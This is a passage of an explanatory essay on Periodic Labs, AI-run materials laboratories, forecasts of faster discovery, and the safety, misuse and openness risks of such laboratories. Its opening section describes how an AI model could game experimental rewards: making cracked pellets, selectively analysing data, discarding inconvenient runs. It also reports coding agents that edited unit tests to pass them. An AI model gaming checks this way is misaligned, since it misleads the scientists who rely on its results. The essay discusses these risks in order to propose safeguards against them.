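Hacking a reward means raising the score without doing what the designers wanted. Cubuk told Midha that a physical measurement is "hard to hack, unlike these other LLM training techniques". He was talking about properties such as strength and toughness, and his argument is a good one for those. A machine pulls on a metal bar until it breaks, and the model can't change the force this takes by writing persuasively.

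Superconductivity leaves more room for error. If cracks in a pellet divert the current away from the voltage probes, the voltmeter can read zero when nothing is superconducting. A model could learn to cheat the measurement by making pellets that crack this way. It could also exploit a wrong interpretation of an accurate measurement. A team in South Korea made such a mistake, without AI, in 2023 when it announced that a material called LK-99 superconducted above room temperature, partly because its resistance dropped sharply. The drop was real, but other physicists traced it to copper sulphide, an impurity that changes its crystal structure near the temperature where the drop occurred.

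A reward can also measure something slightly different from the goal. In *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an AI system improved a treatment for water polluted with dye. Over 15 rounds, the share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%, which corresponds to removing 98.5% of the remaining dye. Because this reward measures only colour, a treatment that broke the dye into colourless, harmful fragments would score just as well. Anyone who wanted drinkable water would need another test.

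A language model would have the most opportunity to cheat when interpreting results, because much of that work happens in software. The model might choose which part of a scan to fit, or discard an inconvenient run as faulty. If it could try 20 ways of analysing a worthless sample, each with an independent 5% chance of a false pass, it would get at least one pass 64% of the time. Some coding agents have cheated similarly, by editing the unit tests they were supposed to pass or writing code that works only on the tested cases.

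The networks that Periodic can use as reward functions are easier to exploit than experiments in a furnace. Like the network that learned human preferences for ChatGPT, they have to extrapolate to cases unlike their training data, and a model trained to maximize their scores will tend to find cases where those scores are too high. Experiments can reveal these errors, but only for the candidates that somebody makes.

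So Cubuk's claim is strongest for a direct measurement that the model can influence only by making a better material. Developers can bring other rewards closer to that. Bai and colleagues froze their reviewed procedure and had the control software reject any later change to the file. A laboratory could protect its analysis software in the same way, and not let the model that chooses the experiments also grade them. It could also keep its samples so they can be measured again. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) compared recipes written by people and by language models, and the team stored every powder they made at Johns Hopkins University.

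Replication by an outside laboratory would be the most convincing check, since that laboratory would have its own furnace, instruments and software. It is too slow to provide the reward for each experiment, but Periodic could send other laboratories a random sample of its passes every month, along with some failures, and use their results to estimate how often its own reward is wrong.

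## What faster discovery would mean, and its risks

Fedus thinks AI could speed up work on physical materials by "an order of magnitude or two", or ten to a hundred times. He gave that estimate on No Priors in April 2026, when host Elad Gil asked what the world would look like in ten years if Periodic succeeded. He added that atoms are hard to work with and that physics sets limits. OpenAI aims for a smaller speed-up in its own science programme, to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5". Both are ambitions, and nobody has shown a speed-up of either size across materials science.

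### General intelligence and early release

Gil also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Fedus thinks treating intelligence as a single quantity is a mistake. He said a system can be world class in one area of mathematics and then do as badly as a weak high-school student when the questions change slightly. He also complained of a "mythology" around AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). HumanX's conference biography, *William (Liam) Fedus*, nevertheless describes him as building "superintelligent scientific systems". That description is compatible with his complaint if it means systems far better than people at science in particular.

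When Gil asked how soon machines would direct their own improvement, Fedus said this is roughly happening now in software engineering. He said AI research will follow more slowly, because an experiment there means training a model and waiting hours for the result. He expects the same in the rest of the world "with some delay", once AI systems can run experiments there.

Fedus has said little in public about the dangers of autonomous laboratories. The closest he comes is a remark on The Frontier, a podcast he recorded in autumn 2026. In 机器之心's account, he strongly supports OpenAI's practice of releasing systems early, so that the world can adjust gradually while developers learn where the systems fail. He was talking about OpenAI's products, and the remark shouldn't be read as a policy for laboratories, because a company that can withdraw a faulty chatbot can't undo a fire or recall a recipe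 that others have copied.

### Does the need for experiments slow AI down?

People who worry about runaway self-improvement could find Fedus's argument reassuring. If discovery depends on experiments, an AI system that rewrites its own code every week still has to wait for experiments to finish, and better software alone can't quickly transform the physical world. He makes the same point with his example of a coding model that can't cure cancer. *Lessons from Liam Fedus*, a summary of his talks and interviews, includes a similar example from a keynote, in which even a very capable AI system for particle physics might need a new accelerator.

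But Periodic aims to make experiments faster. If autonomous laboratories succeed, slow experiments will be less of a limit, and the argument will be less reassuring. A safety plan that relies on experiments being slow therefore depends on companies like Periodic failing, or at least taking a long time to succeed.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that greater intelligence might not help particle physicists much, because they have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He also listed the fixed speed of cells, animals and machines as a limit on what intelligence can do. Yet he expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because a capable enough system would gradually find ways around such limits, for instance by designing better experiments and instruments. In *The Adolescence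 of Technology* (January 2026), an essay on the dangers of AI, he wrote that AI might be only a year or two from building its successors by itself.

Yuan Cao, a former Google DeepMind researcher who co-founded the start-up Unreasonable Labs, expects much slower change. 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean离职创立Discovery Loop，AI for Science赛道爆发* (2026) reports an August interview in which he called physical verification the biggest bottleneck and put independent, Nobel-level discoveries by AI at least 20 to 30 years away. He thinks AI can recombine the concepts it has but can't form new ones, as people once formed the concept of number, and that forming new concepts may be impossible for any computer program.

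Mathematics has moved quickly since then. In September, according to 机器之心, OpenAI announced that an internal model had directed more than ten thousand AI agents for about 88 hours and produced a proof related to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Such results make a wait of decades look doubtful wherever reasoning is the main obstacle. Cao's point about physical verification is stronger, since proofs don't require physical experiments. Amodei would accept that point, so the two men disagree mostly about how far intelligence can reduce the number of experiments, and how soon.

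### What sets the pace

The effect of faster reasoning depends on how much of the work is reasoning. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the time by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

Suppose one round of work takes 20 days: 17 for reading, planning and interpreting results, 2 in the furnace and 1 for measurement, so *p* is 0.85. Making the reasoning ten times faster makes the round about four times faster. Even if the reasoning took no time, the round would still take 3 days, which is less than a sevenfold speed-up. To reach Fedus's hundredfold figure, a laboratory would also have to run many experiments at once or need fewer of them.

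A hundred furnaces can make a hundred times as many samples as one, but a search of 50 three-day rounds, each depending on the one before, would still take 150 days. Better predictions could cut the number of rounds. *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a model from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that predicts which compounds will appear as certain mixtures heat up, including temporary ones and unwanted impurities. Heating each sample would take as long as before, but a chemist could skip recipes that the model predicts will fail.

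Powder synthesis is fairly quick for experimental science. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that a biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative, whereas a computer can check a mathematical candidate for almost nothing. A furnace run falls between the two. Amodei's estimate for biology therefore doesn't transfer directly to materials, where early experiments may be faster.

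The surplus of data at Periodic's first small laboratory suggests that experiments aren't always the limit. Fedus told No Priors that better automation soon creates a bottleneck in intelligence, so a laboratory needs to improve both. In the example above, the furnace would then sit idle until people had read the results. This account comes from one company, which sells AI for interpreting data, but it is plausible. It is also consistent with the case for more experiments, because a laboratory can have thousands of unread diffraction patterns and still lack the measurement that would settle a question.

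New laboratories also take time to build. Fedus said that Periodic spends most of its capital on computing, but that physical equipment has long lead times and is difficult to keep calibrated. Automation needs careful design for each task. He thinks a dexterous humanoid robot that could walk into an unfamiliar laboratory and follow instructions would help greatly, though Periodic doesn't need one to produce reliable data now. 虎嗅网's *AI for Science爆发* (2026), another write-up of Cao's interview, reports that robots' precision and speed are still a bottleneck.

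Manufacturing can take longer than all of this. Physicists discovered the first copper-oxide superconductors in 1986, but companies took about two decades to start selling long lengths of tape made from YBCO, one of the best of them. YBCO is a brittle ceramic, and current passes poorly between grains that don't line up, so engineers had to learn to grow a thin, well-aligned layer over hundreds of metres of metal. AI could help with that work too. But companies would still have to build a factory and test whether its product lasts through years of use, so a 200-kelvin superconductor found next year might still not be in power grids a decade later.

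### A warning about evidence of acceleration

In 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* seemed to provide direct evidence that AI speeds up materials discovery. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described a large company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in randomly chosen waves. He reported that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. Prominent economists praised the work.

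In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not explain what it had found, citing student privacy. The figures now support no conclusion for or against AI. They had been persuasive because random assignment is a strong design, but it is worthless if readers can't trust the data, and few could check whether the materials existed.

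Evidence from other sources supports weaker claims. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cite a large analysis in which researchers who used AI published more and received more citations, while the range of topics the community studied narrowed. More papers could mean faster discovery, or just more papers on subjects where data is plentiful. As of July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues knew of no verified case in which an AI system had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without people doing part of the work.

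### Accidents with heat and chemicals

The most immediate danger in a powder laboratory is an ordinary accident. The compound with the record critical temperature, about 135 kelvin, contains mercury, which evaporates when heated, so chemists usually make the compound in a sealed container. If the container bursts, it releases toxic vapour. Some other powders catch fire or give off heat once they start to react. If Periodic rewarded only the critical temperature, training could push the AI scientist towards such ingredients, because the score would include no penalty for using them.

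A laboratory can limit the AI system to approved ingredients and small quantities, and require a person to approve anything else. Having a person approve every recipe soon becomes impractical, because 500 recipes a day at two minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend checking any high-consequence action against measurements that the AI system doesn't control. For a furnace, that could mean a second temperature sensor that cuts the power if the furnace gets too hot, regardless of the software's commands. Industrial furnaces have long had such cut-offs, which is good evidence that they prevent overheating. Cut-offs don't prevent dangerous mixtures, so the limits on ingredients matter just as much.

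US workplace rules already require laboratories to have a chemical hygiene plan, train their staff and keep exposures below legal limits. California enforces its own version, which covers Periodic's laboratory in Menlo Park. Robots can help protect employees by keeping them away from hot furnaces and toxic dust, but a laboratory that runs overnight may have nobody there to notice smoke. Little public data exists on accidents in autonomous laboratories, so it is too early to say whether they are safer overall than conventional ones.

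### Weapons and other misuse

The best-known fears about AI misuse concern biology, and Amodei wrote in his 2026 essay that this area worries him most. Those fears apply less easily to Periodic's first laboratory, which heats powders in a furnace, and a lone attacker would gain little from it. A pathogen can spread from a tiny sample because it copies itself, but an attacker would have to manufacture a new ceramic in quantity and build something with it to make a weapon. The laboratory's methods also don't suit nerve agents, which are organic molecules that chemists make in solution and that a furnace at 900 °C would destroy.

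Faster discovery could also give governments new military technology. TBPN Digest's *Periodic Labs emerges from stealth to build AI scientists for materials discovery* (2025) mentions heat shields among the custom materials that Periodic might develop. A heat shield can protect a returning spacecraft or a missile's warhead. Periodic is seeking defence customers, so some military use is part of its business, and controlling which militaries benefit is the harder problem.

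Export controls are the main legal tool for that. US rules already list composite superconducting wire that works above 115 kelvin, in lengths over 100 metres or amounts over 100 grams. Wire made from a 200-kelvin superconductor would fall under them, and exports to some countries would need a licence. Sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The rules generally don't apply to published information, so they would do little to stop a recipe from spreading after it appeared in a journal.

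Controls on who can use an autonomous laboratory are weaker. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that screening remains largely voluntary at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment. They describe a proposal for cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, to check each customer's identity and form a security consortium like the one in commercial gene synthesis. For materials, checking the customer would be more useful than checking the order. A gene-synthesis company can compare an order with known dangerous sequences, but no list of crystals can show whether a heat-resistant ceramic is for a spacecraft or a missile. However, there is no record yet of how well customer checks work for materials.

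### False findings and private results

A fast laboratory can also produce mistakes faster than others can catch them. Suppose it announces 40 findings a week, 10% of them wrong, and outside scientists can check only 5. After a year, 1,820 findings would remain unchecked, and about 182 of those would be false. Other AI systems might train on them or use them to plan experiments. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues think verifying a candidate discovery is already harder than producing one.

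They want laboratories to keep a record of each run, including the plan, the software's actions, the versions of the data and models, and any human approvals. The A-Lab dispute gives some support for this openness, since outside chemists found the problems by examining diffraction patterns the team had published. Records don't increase the capacity to check results, though. A laboratory could also hold back its claims until it has repeated the experiment, and label unrepeated results as candidates.

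US rules on research misconduct cover fabricated and falsified results in federally funded work, so they mostly don't apply to a privately funded company. They also exclude honest error, which is the more likely problem here. Securities law forbids such a company from misleading its investors, which gives some protection against knowingly false announcements but not against honest mistakes such as a badly fitted diffraction pattern.

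Another risk is that results stay private. According to TBPN Digest, Periodic plans to publish selectively, when doing so would advance the wider community, and has started a grant programme for academic researchers. If Periodic keeps its failed experiments private, other laboratories will go on repeating them, and the gap that Fedus sees in the literature will remain for everyone else. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues name Periodic among the well-funded companies that had released little peer-reviewed evidence by July 2026.

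One compromise would be to release negative results after a delay of, say, two years, when they are worth less to competitors. AlphaFold, which was trained on public data, shows what such sharing can do. But no general rule obliges a private company to share its data. A patent must explain how to make the invention but doesn't have to list the recipes that failed, and a company can keep an invention secret instead of patenting it. For a few materials with obvious military uses, secrecy may be safer.

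### Would a narrower AI be safer?

Nathan Labenz said when introducing the founders on The Cognitive Revolution that he had long thought the best route to safe AI may be a set of superintelligent systems, each confined to one domain. An AI system that advances physics does not need to be good at persuasion or at modelling what people think, and without those skills it would be less able to manipulate anyone. Neither founder made this argument in the conversation.

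Parts of Periodic's system fit the idea well. A network that takes the positions of atoms and returns an energy can't persuade anyone. The language model that directs the work fits less well. Fedus told No Priors that Periodic builds on open-source models that have already learned from tens of trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, and also uses closed ones. Such models can write code and persuasive prose before they are trained on any diffraction patterns. Mid-training adds physics and chemistry without deliberately removing those abilities.

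Periodic could restrict what the model can do, for example by letting it send recipes to the furnace but not use the internet or write to people outside the company. That would provide some of the protection Labenz has in mind, as long as the restrictions held. It would also make the model less useful as a copilot, which has to read a customer's documents and discuss them with engineers.

Fedus's remarks on uneven intelligence suggest that a system could be superb at physics and poor at persuasion. But he also said that generalisation can be unintuitive, so developers would have to test for dangerous skills rather than assume that a system trained on physics lacked them.

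A narrow system can still be dangerous within its domain. A model could design explosives without having social skills, for example. Periodic also plans to work in more than one domain, and each new one could bring different hazards. If the company added solution chemistry to its furnace work, the difference between making powders and making nerve agents would no longer be reassuring, and the company would need new limits on ingredients and customers before the first experiment.
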